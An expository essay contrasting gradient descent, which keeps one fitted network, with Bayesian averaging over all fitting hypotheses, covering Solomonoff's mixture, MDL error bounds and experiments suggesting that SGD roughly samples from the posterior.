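# Gradient descent as a search for one model, and Bayesian averaging over all hypotheses that fit

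## What a fitted network is and what a Bayesian keeps

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given an input, such as a photograph or the first half of a sentence, it returns a probability for each possible output. Engineers train the network by starting from random weights and changing them a little at a time until it gives high probability to the right outputs on a set of examples. The standard procedure is gradient descent, which ends with one setting of the weights. The network with that setting is called the fitted network, and it alone makes every later prediction.

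A Bayesian assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set, updates those probabilities as data come in, and predicts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by probability. A hypothesis that fits the data stays in the average even if another is more probable. The limiting case is the Solomonoff mixture, which averages over every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

A hypothesis here is a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes, including outcomes nobody has seen yet. A fitted network is one such rule. Gradient descent and Bayesian inference both start with data and many candidate rules, but gradient descent returns a single rule, while Bayesian inference returns a probability for each candidate. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and some doubt that the two methods differ so sharply.

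### Gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For networks that output probabilities, the usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. The training loss is the average over all the training examples.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Moving every weight a small distance against its slope lowers the loss:

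new weights = old weights − α × gradient

Here α, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The computer then recomputes the gradient at the new weights and takes another step. With billions of examples, the exact gradient takes too long to compute at each step, so, as Cho explains in *Machine Learning* (2025), practitioners estimate it from a small random sample of examples (stochastic gradient descent). They stop when the loss has roughly levelled off or when they have used up their allotted computing time.

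We can see this in a network with a single weight w and no input. Its output is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the probability that the next outcome is a 1, and its training data are three 1s and one 0. The gradient of the average log loss is p − 0.75, the predicted frequency of 1s minus the observed frequency. If training starts at w = 0, p is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.25. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises w to 0.25 and p to 0.56, and the second raises p to 0.61. The steps shrink as p approaches 0.75, where the gradient is zero.

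### Bayes' rule and the average

A Bayesian needs two ingredients for each hypothesis h. The prior, P(h), is its probability before the data D. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability that h gives to the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of h once the data are in:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the sum of the numerators over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

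*Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook, illustrates Bayes' rule with a medical test. A cancer affects 0.8% of a population. The test is positive for 98% of the people who have it and negative for 97% of those who do not. For a patient with a positive result, the numerator for cancer is 0.98 × 0.008, or 0.0078, and for no cancer it is 0.03 × 0.992, or 0.0298. So the posterior probability of cancer is 0.21. "No cancer" is still the more probable hypothesis, but a doctor who kept only that hypothesis would ignore about a one-in-five chance of cancer.

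To predict a new outcome y for an input x, the Bayesian takes what each hypothesis predicts, multiplies it by that hypothesis's posterior, and adds up:

P(y | x, D) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) × P(h | D)

For a neural network, the hypotheses are weight settings, which vary continuously, so an integral replaces the sum. The result is called the posterior predictive average, and computing it is called Bayesian model averaging. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) points out that the formula separates two kinds of uncertainty. P(y | x, h) represents chance within a hypothesis, such as how a fair coin will land, and P(h | D) represents epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which hypothesis is right.

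*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) stresses that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is correct, and averages only because the data are too limited to identify it. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that nobody can compute the posterior or the integral exactly for real networks. Every practical version of the method is therefore an approximation, typically an average over a modest number of weight settings.

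### What training approximates

The loss that gradient descent lowers translates exactly into the quantities in Bayes' rule, although gradient descent does not appear to involve probabilities of hypotheses.

If the examples are independent, the likelihood of a weight setting is the product of the probabilities it gives to the observed outcomes. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the total log loss, so the weights with the lowest log loss have the highest likelihood. In the one-weight network, the likelihood is p³(1 − p), which is 0.0625 at the start and reaches its maximum of 0.105 at p = 0.75, where gradient descent converged. Mitchell derives the same correspondence for networks that predict probabilities, and shows that the older practice of minimising squared error also maximises likelihood if the noise in the data follows a bell curve.

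The prior enters through weight decay, a penalty on large weights that *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a strong default in practice. The engineer adds (λ/2) × (the sum of the squared weights) to the average loss, with λ setting the strength. In Bayes' rule, the log posterior equals the log likelihood plus the log prior plus a constant. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero with variance s², minus its logarithm is w²/(2s²) plus a constant, which also penalises the squared weight. The two expressions match when s² = 1/(Nλ), where N is the number of examples; *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the full derivation. Strong weight decay thus corresponds to a narrow prior, under which large weights are improbable. According to *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), a penalty on the absolute size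 of the weights corresponds to a different prior, the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. With no penalty, the prior is flat and only the likelihood affects the fit.

The weight setting that minimises the penalised loss is therefore the one with the highest posterior probability density, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It also gives the shortest total description of the hypothesis and the data, because −log₂ P(h) is the length in bits of the best code for the hypothesis, and −log₂ P(D | h) is the length of the best code for the data once the hypothesis is known. Choosing a hypothesis this way is called the minimum description length (MDL) principle. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) describes training an ordinary neural network with a suitable penalty as a search for an MDL estimate, after which only that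 model makes predictions.

Training searches for the MAP estimate but does not reliably find it, so the MAP estimate is an idealisation of the trained network. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) can keep the last weights of a training run as the MAP estimate because its example, logistic regression, has a loss surface with a single minimum. The loss surface of a deep network has many. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) observes that runs from different random starting points end at local maxima of the posterior, whose probabilities may differ considerably. Practitioners also save intermediate weight settings, or checkpoints, and pick the best by a criterion other than the training loss. Cho identifies this step as the point where learning differs from optimisation.

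Even a perfect MAP estimate would be a point estimate, a single hypothesis that represents the whole posterior. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe this as a limiting case of the Bayesian average. If we assume that the entire posterior sits on the MAP weights, the averaging formula gives the fitted network's ordinary prediction. This approximation does little harm if the posterior has a sharp peak and the predictions barely vary across it.

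Keeping only one weight setting sometimes does little harm even when the posterior is broad. Give the one-weight network a weight decay of λ = 0.1, which corresponds to a prior variance of 2.5. The MAP estimate now predicts a 1 with probability 0.676. With only four examples, weights that give probabilities from about 0.5 to 0.85 remain quite plausible. For this one prediction on this problem, the Bayesian average over all the weights is still 0.667, because the higher and lower predictions on either side of the peak nearly cancel.

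### Weights, circuits and functions

One setting of the weights is not quite the same as one hypothesis. Suppose that in a training set of coloured shapes, every red square has the label 1 and every blue circle has the label 0, and that a network has learned to give the label 1 only to objects that are both red and square.

That input-output rule is the function the network computes. The circuit is the computation inside the network that produces the behaviour, and different circuits can compute the same function. One might add a signal for "red" to a signal for "square" and answer 1 only if the total is high enough. Another might start from the answer 1 and cancel it if it detects blue or roundness. Many weight settings can also implement the same circuit. For example, a layer of ten interchangeable units can be reordered, along with the units' connections, in 3,628,800 ways, and each order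 is a different weight setting with the same circuit and function.

Because of this redundancy, the most probable weight setting may not compute the most probable function. The MAP estimate is the weight setting at the highest point of the posterior, but a function's probability comes from all the weight settings that compute it. A function with a tall, narrow peak can therefore be less probable than one with a low, wide plateau. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this happens in practice, and that the functions that do well on new data occupy the larger volume even where the highest point lies elsewhere. However, weight settings that compute the same function add no variety to the average, because they all make the same predictions.

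Different functions can fit the same training set. If every example is a red square labeled 1 or a blue circle labeled 0, "label 1 if square" and "label 1 if red" both fit, but they disagree on a blue square. More training on red squares and blue circles can't separate them. Mitchell proves that if the data contain no noise and the prior gives all hypotheses equal probability, every hypothesis that fits is a maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, and which one a learner returns depends on the learner. Modern networks are usually in a similar position, according to Wilson and Izmailov, who describe them as highly underspecified by the available data.

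### Three rules and a blue square

The Bayesian now considers four rules for the coloured shapes, with the priors below. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Bayes' rule.

| Rule | Prior | Fits the data? | Posterior | Label for a blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if square | 0.32 | yes | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 if red | 0.28 | yes | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 only if red and square | 0.20 | yes | 0.25 | 0 |
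| always 1 | 0.20 | no | 0 | 1 |

The blue circles are inconsistent with "always 1", so its likelihood is 0. The other three rules give the observed labels probability 1. Their priors add up to 0.80, and dividing each prior by 0.80 gives that rule's posterior.

Suppose the next input is a blue square. The MAP estimate, "1 if square", predicts the label 1, but the Bayesian average gives the label 0 a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The most probable rule therefore predicts the less probable label. Mitchell makes the same point with posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

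For a red circle, only "1 if red" predicts the label 1, and the average gives the label 0 a probability of 0.65. Someone who followed the weighted vote on every shape would label only red squares 1, just as the least probable of the three surviving rules does. In other problems, the vote can produce a set of labels that matches none of the hypotheses under consideration.

The example depends on no rule having more than half of the posterior. If further evidence had raised "1 if square" to 0.55, the average would also favour the label 1 for the blue square, and the two methods would differ only in confidence. Each rule assigns its answer probability 1, so all the uncertainty in the example is epistemic, and keeping only one rule removes it. If the blue square turns out to have the label 0, the average in the table has a log loss of 0.51, while the MAP estimate has an infinite log loss. A real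 network seldom outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the example exaggerates this difference.

What changes, then, when the other rules are discarded? It depends on how much they disagree about new inputs, on whether averaging them predicts better, and on what somebody has to decide with the prediction. There are five main positions on how a fitted network relates to the Bayesian average:

- Discarding hypotheses that fit the data throws away information that prediction and decision need, so a fitted network is a poor substitute for the average.
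- Training acts roughly like a posterior draw, which picks one hypothesis at random with its posterior probability, so the fitted network is a typical sample and need not sit at the peak.
- Training is a local search, and the path it takes can favour hypotheses that the posterior would not.
- One good model is enough for most purposes, because the alternatives mostly agree with it or cost more to keep than they return.
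- A single network can learn to weigh several hypotheses internally, so that one setting of the weights need not mean one hypothesis about the world.

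## The case for keeping every hypothesis

The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that if more than one theory is consistent with the data, we should keep them all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) retells an example from one of his followers. Someone sees a dead body a long way off. Poison, disease or an attack would each explain the death, and nobody can tell which it was without a closer look, so the observer should keep every possible cause on the list in order to include the true one. Training a network goes against this advice because it keeps only one of the hypotheses that fit.

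In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction that follows the advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, credits him with uniting Epicurus's principle, Occam's razor and Bayes' rule in one formal theory. The case for keeping every hypothesis rests on theorems about how well this theory predicts, and on how much worse a predictor can do if it uses only the most probable hypothesis.

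### Why equal weights are not enough

Suppose your watch shows one o'clock. It may be right, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten o'clock and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. All three hypotheses fit what the watch shows, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a watch would be useless to anyone who believed them equally.

Equal weights can even make learning impossible. Suppose a learner predicts 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls, and its hypotheses are all the possible sequences of colours, each with the same prior. After 999 black balls, two sequences still fit, one ending in black and one in white, so the probability that the last ball is black is 0.5. The probability of black was also 0.5 at every earlier draw, so the learner's predictions never improved, even though it kept every hypothesis that fit and applied Bayes'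 rule correctly.

If instead each possible number of black balls from 0 to 1,000 has the same prior, and all orders of a given number are equally likely, then the probability of another black ball after 999 black balls is 0.999. Rathmanner and Hutter use these two priors to show that "treat all hypotheses equally" depends on what one chooses to count. Infinitely many separate hypotheses cannot all have the same positive prior, because the priors would add up to infinity instead of 1.

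Solomonoff's scheme keeps all the theories, as Epicurus advised, and follows Occam's razor by giving simpler ones more prior weight. Bayes' rule then changes the weights as data come in. People usually read the razor as advice to keep only the simplest theory that fits, which contradicts Epicurus.

### The Solomonoff mixture

The theory treats data as a sequence of symbols, and the task is to predict the next one. Many other tasks fit this form. To classify images, for example, we can write each image followed by its label, then predict the label that comes after the latest image.

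Call a hypothesis ν, and let ν(x) be the probability it gives to a sequence that starts with x. Each hypothesis has a prior weight w_ν, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is the weighted sum:

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

The predicted probability that the symbol a follows the sequence x is ξ(xa)/ξ(x), where xa is x with a added at the end. This is the Bayesian average from the previous section in another notation, because w_ν ν(x)/ξ(x) is the posterior probability of ν.

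Solomonoff's version includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The measure of simplicity is K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on some fixed universal machine (a machine that can run any program). The prior weight is

w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

A hypothesis with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. Each extra bit halves the weight, but no computable hypothesis gets a weight of zero. The weights add up to at most 1 because the machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another.

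Another way to define almost the same mixture is to feed the universal machine random bits from a fair coin and take the probability that its output starts with x. A particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs contribute most, and a sequence that many programs can print gets a contribution from each of them. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Hutter rescales them to add up to exactly 1.

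### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose one of the hypotheses, μ, is true, in the sense that the data really come from it. The predictor doesn't know which one it is. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on how far the mixture's predictions can stray from the true probabilities, added up over the whole infinite future:

Σₜ E Σₐ (μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past))² ≤ ln(1/w_μ)

Here t runs over the time steps, a runs over the possible next symbols, and E is the average over the sequences μ could produce. Solomonoff proved this for the universal mixture, but Poland and Hutter state it for any list of hypotheses that contains the true one, with any positive weights.

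The proof starts from the sum that defines ξ(x). This sum contains the term w_μ μ(x) and no negative terms, so ξ(x) is at least w_μ μ(x). Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w_μ). The total is a sum over steps, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before. On average, the excess at a single step is the relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the true probabilities and the mixture's. By a standard inequality, this is at least as large as the squared distance between them, so adding up the steps gives the bound.

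Since the total error is finite, the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones with probability 1. If the truth has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the bound on the total is 6.93, and the expected number of steps at which the mixture is off by more than 0.1 is at most 693. The theorem does not restrict when these steps occur, so they may come late.

With the universal prior, ln(1/w_μ) is K(μ) × ln 2. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the total squared error is therefore at most 69.3. Chernov and colleagues explain that one cannot expect to do much better on binary sequences that follow a fixed rule, because each symbol provides at most one bit of information about the rule, and the predictor must learn the rule before it can predict reliably.

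Hutter gives a similar guarantee for the number of wrong guesses. Suppose each predictor picks 0 or 1 at random, with the probabilities it assigns to them. If a predictor that uses the true distribution μ makes E errors on average, the Solomonoff mixture makes at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, if K(μ) is 100 bits and the predictor using μ makes a million errors, the mixture makes at most about 11,800 more, or 1.2%. If the predictor using μ makes no errors, the mixture makes at most about 69.

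The bound can be very loose. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats a single random full-colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Describing the image takes about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors, even though any sensible predictor would predict the same image again after a few copies. They prove a bound on future errors that depends on the number of bits needed to describe the true hypothesis given the past, plus a small term for the length of the past. After one image, this bound allows only a constant number of errors.

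### What a predictor loses by keeping one hypothesis

The Bayesian can save a lot of work by keeping only the MDL hypothesis, the one with the largest w_ν ν(x). Poland and Hutter studied how this affects the bound and distinguished two main ways to predict with MDL.

Static MDL finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses that hypothesis to predict the next symbol. Dynamic MDL searches separately for each possible next symbol. It adds the symbol to the data, finds the best hypothesis for the longer sequence, and uses that hypothesis's weight times likelihood as the symbol's score. It then rescales the scores to add up to 1, which gives the prediction.

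Poland and Hutter classify penalised network training as static MDL, because it finds one model and uses only that model to predict. Dynamic MDL would need a new training run for every possible next symbol, so people seldom use it.

Static MDL matches real training only approximately. It chooses its hypothesis again after each symbol, whereas engineers usually train a network once and then fix its weights. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, note that some regularisation methods rest on a different theory and do not correspond to a prior. The theorems also assume a learner that always finds the best hypothesis, which real training does not always do.

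Even for this learner, the guarantee is far weaker than the mixture's. For dynamic MDL, the total expected squared error is at most 1/w_μ + ln(1/w_μ). For static MDL, Poland and Hutter prove a bound of 21/w_μ. Both bounds are finite, so MDL's predictions also converge to the true ones. But MDL's bounds grow with 1/w_μ, while the mixture's grows only with the logarithm of 1/w_μ. For the 100-bit truth, the mixture's bound is 69.3 and MDL's bounds are more than 10³⁰.

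The large term comes from the rescaling. Dynamic MDL can use one hypothesis to score a 0 and another to score a 1, so its scores can add up to more than 1. Dividing them by their total then lowers the probability of the symbol that comes next. The loss from a single step may be small, but it can recur for as long as rival hypotheses remain. The mixture's scores come from one fixed weighted sum, so they need no rescaling if each hypothesis's probabilities add up to 1.

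### A row of ones

Poland and Hutter show by example that the weaker bound is not just a defect of the proof. They use N deterministic hypotheses with equal weights. One predicts 1s forever. Each of the others predicts 1s before a certain step and 0s from that step on, with a different step for each, from 1 to N − 1. The true sequence is all 1s.

When N is 1,024, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 at each step up to 1,023. When a 1 appears, that hypothesis is eliminated and the rest remain tied.

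The mixture sets the probability of a 0 to the share of remaining hypotheses that predict a 0. This is 1/1,024 at the first step, 1/1,023 at the second, and 1/2 at step 1,023, when two hypotheses are left. The predictions therefore get worse until the last wrong hypothesis is eliminated, and are perfect after that. The total squared error, counting both symbols at each step, is only 1.29.

Dynamic MDL compares the best hypothesis that continues with a 0 with the best that continues with a 1. Both have a weight of 1/1,024 and fit perfectly, so it gives each symbol a probability of one half, 1,023 times in a row. The hundreds of hypotheses that predict a 1 together get no more weight than the single one that predicts a 0.

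The number of mistakes static MDL makes depends on how it breaks ties. It makes none if it picks the all-ones hypothesis, 1,023 if it always picks the hypothesis whose 0s are about to begin, and about 6.5 on average if it chooses at random among the tied hypotheses.

| Predictor | Probability of a 1 at steps 1 to 1,023 | Total squared error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | falls from 0.999 to 0.5 | 1.29 | 6.93 |
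| Dynamic MDL | 0.5 | 511.5 | 1,031 |
| Static MDL, best tie-breaking | 1 | 0 | 21,504 |
| Static MDL, worst tie-breaking | 0 | 2,046 | 21,504 |

Poland and Hutter give the formula for dynamic MDL, (N − 1)/2, and the other totals follow from the same definitions. The worst case for static MDL does not require exact ties. If the prior is slightly lower for each hypothesis whose 0s start later, and lowest for the all-ones hypothesis, the most probable remaining hypothesis is wrong at all 1,023 steps.

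The gap comes from how much weight each mistake removes. Suppose every hypothesis is deterministic and the Bayesian predicts whichever symbol has more weight. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong symbol, and the data eliminate all of it. The true hypothesis always keeps its weight, w_μ. Since the total starts at 1 and can't fall below w_μ, the Bayesian makes at most log₂(1/w_μ) mistakes, which is ten for 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. In the row of ones, it makes at most one mistake, at the final tie.

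Each time static MDL makes a mistake, the data eliminate the hypothesis it used, but may eliminate no others. That hypothesis had a weight of at least w_μ, or MDL would have chosen the truth instead. Since the weights sum to at most 1, static MDL can make at most 1/w_μ − 1 mistakes, which is 1,023 here.

The example depends heavily on its prior, though. Most people would find "1s forever" more plausible than "1s until step 683, then 0s", and the universal prior would normally give it more weight, because a program for the second rule has to contain the number 683. If the all-ones hypothesis has half of the total weight, static MDL picks it at once and makes no mistakes. Keeping only one hypothesis is dangerous when the true one has a small prior weight and many rivals have about as much or more. Poland and Hutter similarly conclude that MDL users should choose the hypotheses and the prior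 with some care.

### When the data contain chance

MDL can also go wrong with only two hypotheses. In an example from Poland and Hutter, a coin is either fair or always lands on 0, with equal prior weight, and the true hypothesis is "fair". Half the time, the first toss gives a 0. "Always 0" then fits better than "fair", so static MDL selects it and assigns probability zero to a 1 on the next toss. Its expected log loss is therefore infinite. The mixture assigns that 1 a probability of 1/6, and its total excess log loss over the true hypothesis never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

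Squared error penalizes bad predictions less severely, since one can add at most 2 to the total. Even so, Poland and Hutter (2006) show in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that the exponential gap can appear even when the hypotheses are all coins with different biases. The true coin is again fair, and the other hypotheses give a 1 with probabilities of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, approaching one half. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, static MDL's total squared error is at least 24.3, while the mixture's can't exceed 6.93.

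This loss is less worrying than the one in the row of ones, where dynamic MDL's error stays constant for 1,023 steps. With the coins, the error is roughly proportional to 1/n after n tosses, and the total is large only because the error shrinks so slowly. Poland and Hutter call the coins' behaviour tolerable and that of the row of ones critical. They also cite results showing that with independent data from a fixed source, the tolerable pattern always holds if the prior gives little enough weight to its long tail of hypotheses.

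### Objections

The bound assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses. For the universal mixture, this means only that some program can compute the true probabilities, which Poland and Hutter consider a very weak condition. The assumption is much stronger for a small class, such as networks of one fixed design. MDL's guarantees depend on it too, and Poland and Hutter point out that both methods can fail badly when it is false.

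The universal mixture is also impossible to compute. To find ξ(x) exactly, we would need to know which programs will ever print x, and no procedure can settle this for every program. We can approximate ξ(x) by running more programs for longer and adding each one's weight when it prints x. The estimate rises towards the right value, but we never know how far off it is. Rathmanner and Hutter call such a quantity semi-computable. This property makes the mixture a member of its own class of hypotheses, but it doesn't make the mixture usable. Poland and Hutter accept that universal prediction is infeasible and value the theory for exploring the limits of induction by computer.

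Solomonoff's bound does not depend on the universal class, so it also holds for the 1,024 hypotheses above, where the average takes a few additions. For classes of intermediate size, such as neural networks, the exact average is infeasible to compute, and even a good approximation takes a lot of computation. The theorem covers only the exact average. An average over a few networks does not have the same guarantee, because it gives every omitted hypothesis a weight of zero.

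The universal prior also depends on the choice of machine. A short program on one machine may be longer on another, but by at most the length of a program that makes the second machine simulate the first. If that program is 20 bits long, changing machines can raise the mixture's bound by at most 13.9, but can multiply MDL's bound by about a million. The mixture is therefore much less sensitive to this choice, and with enough data the predictions of mixtures based on different machines almost surely converge.

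When data are short, the mixture's predictions can depend heavily on the choice of machine. One can design a machine on which "ten 0s, then 1s forever" has a shorter program than "0s forever", and a reasoner who uses it may confidently expect a 1 after ten 0s. The theory doesn't rule out this machine. Defenders of the mixture usually reply that predictions based on different machines agree in the long run, and they answer the incomputability objection by proposing computable approximations. These replies are hard to combine, because the long-run agreement holds for the exact mixtures, and computable approximations to two of them do not always converge.

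A more specific objection is that the exponential gap between MDL and the mixture may not apply to neural networks. Their weights vary continuously, and the gap can vanish in smooth families of hypotheses. For such families, Poland and Hutter report that the mixture's total squared error typically grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, and that MDL's behaves similarly under certain conditions, including a particular choice of prior.

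Suppose a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand. After s 1s in n tosses, averaging over all the biases gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is a 1, which is Laplace's rule of succession. The MAP estimate is s/n. After three 1s in four tosses, averaging gives 0.667 and the MAP estimate gives 0.75. After 300 in 400, they give 0.749 and 0.75, so keeping the whole posterior hardly matters.

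However, a smooth prior gives every exact value of the bias a probability of zero. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a reasoner with a smooth prior over the proportion of ravens that are black. Even after seeing a million black ravens and no others, the reasoner still gives the hypothesis that all ravens are black a probability of zero. The universal prior avoids this problem because it gives every computable hypothesis a probability above zero.

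A network's continuous weights can also encode rules that are quite distinct. The hypotheses that a coin has a bias of 0.75 or 0.74 give nearly the same predictions, but "label 1 if square" and "label 1 if red", from the previous section, give a blue square opposite labels even though both fit the same training set. The similar rates for smooth families don't help with a shape that the training data never included.

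Solomonoff's bound covers this case because the proof works for any sequence of inputs, as long as the true rule is in the class. Suppose the true rule is "label 1 only if red and square", which had a prior of 0.20. The average's total squared error is then at most ln 5, or about 1.61. If a blue square comes next and then a red circle, both labeled 0, static MDL gets both wrong because it first follows "1 if square" and then switches to "1 if red". The weighted vote gets the blue square right and the red circle wrong.

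## The view that training draws a model from something like the posterior

The weak guarantees for MDL in the previous section apply to a learner that always keeps the most probable hypothesis. Chris Mingard, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis, who worked together at Oxford, think that training instead returns something close to a draw from the posterior. Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, has defended a similar view by comparing a network's weights with computer programs.

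Skalse recommended the work to AI safety researchers in a blog post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. A review published with the post sums up the claim as a simple model in which training returns weights roughly as if it had sampled them from a posterior. The prior is the distribution from which engineers draw the starting weights, and the posterior is that distribution conditioned on the weights fitting the training data as well as possible. Gradient descent never computes this posterior, so any agreement with it must come from how many weight settings compute each function.

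### How much of weight space a function fills

If we set all the weights of an untrained network at random, it computes some function f. The probability of getting f in this way is the function's prior, P(f). We can think of it as the volume of weight space that computes f, with each region counted in proportion to how often the random weights land there. If the training labels contain no noise, Bayes' rule only has to remove the functions that fail to fit:

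P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here S is the training set, and P(S) is the total prior of all the functions that fit it. If two functions both fit S, the ratio of their posterior probabilities therefore equals the ratio of their volumes. If the coloured-shapes example used a network, a prior of 0.32 for "1 if square" would mean that 32% of random weight settings compute that rule.

The view also holds that simple functions fill far more volume than complicated ones. Bushnaq's analogy to programs exactly 30 bits long shows why this might be so. If a function needs 10 bits, the other 20 can take any value, so about a million of these programs compute it. If a function needs 20 bits, 10 are free, so 1,024 programs compute it. A program picked at random is therefore 1,024 times as likely to compute the simpler function. The two functions' weights in the Solomonoff mixture have the same ratio.

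In a network, the weights take the place of the program. A function that needs only a few units leaves the remaining weights free to vary, so many settings of them compute it. Bushnaq presents this as a simplified story and agrees that what gradient descent can find also matters. The analogy is also limited because a network does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so a function with a short but slow program may have no small circuit.

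### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two probabilities directly. In their main experiment, they trained networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones on 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. Each trained network then labelled 100 new images, and they treated this list of 100 labels as the function the network had learned. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a large enough network could produce any of them while fitting the training images perfectly.

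To estimate P_SGD(f | S), the probability that training ends at f, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times, each time from new random weights. Each run stopped after the first pass in which the network classified every training image correctly. The estimate for f is the share of runs that produced f's list of labels.

The researchers estimated P_B(f | S) with a Gaussian process, because trying random weights and keeping the settings that fit all 10,000 images would take far too long. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the Gaussian process is the limit of infinite width. If the training loss is squared error, the posterior over the outputs has an exact formula. They drew a million samples from this posterior, converted each positive output to one label and every other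 output to the other, and counted the lists again.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function that fits is about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. On the new images, the average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

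More than half of all possible functions mislabel between 47 and 53 of the 100 images, and only about one in 10²⁵ mislabels three or fewer. Both methods must therefore be very strongly biased towards accurate functions. Random weights already have this bias once we condition on the training data, so Mingard and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not the main reason networks do well on new data.

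They found similar agreement for images of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several network designs and variants of gradient descent. The match was usually looser with log loss, for which the posterior has no exact formula, and they suspect that their approximation of it caused some of the difference.

These experiments cover a narrow range of functions. The 100 test images came from the same source as the training images, so the agreement is weak evidence about inputs like the blue square, which combine features in a way the training data never did. The experiments also compared only labels, although two networks can give the same label with very different confidence. Longer lists of test images are impractical because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

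Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic argument for why a search that follows slopes would reproduce the posterior. The probability that training ends at f depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches f. If the functions' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the sizes of their basins should roughly match those differences. The researchers compare this with evolution, in which the RNA shapes that are most common among random sequences are also the ones that mutation and selection tend to reach first.

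### Where training and the posterior differ

The match is only approximate, and it varies with the training settings. With log loss and the Adam optimiser, a popular variant of gradient descent, the average error on the digits was 2.20% when each step used 128 examples and 2.67% when it used 512. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered the error at 512 to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such changes second-order effects because they are small compared with the bias toward accurate functions that all the variants share.

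The neural tangent kernel, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, matched less well. The functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the probability under ordinary training and 77.5% under the Gaussian process.

The largest discrepancy appeared when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The average error was 13.4% for gradient descent and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Sampling might explain some of this low overlap, because two finite samples from a very spread-out distribution will share few functions, but it can't explain the gap in the error rates.

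Mingard and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a network needs a more complicated function to fit random labels, and that the volumes of such functions differ less, so the posterior favors some over others less strongly. Other influences on training can then affect the outcome more. The view therefore holds less well for noisy data, which leave many functions with appreciable probability and so make the choice between one function and the average matter most.

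Critics have a more basic objection, that gradient descent may be unable to reach some of the functions that the posterior favours.

### A prior that offsets the number of functions

Even if each simple function has a large volume, complicated functions can have more volume in total because there are so many more of them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions. They measured a function's complexity K by how far a compression method could shorten its list.

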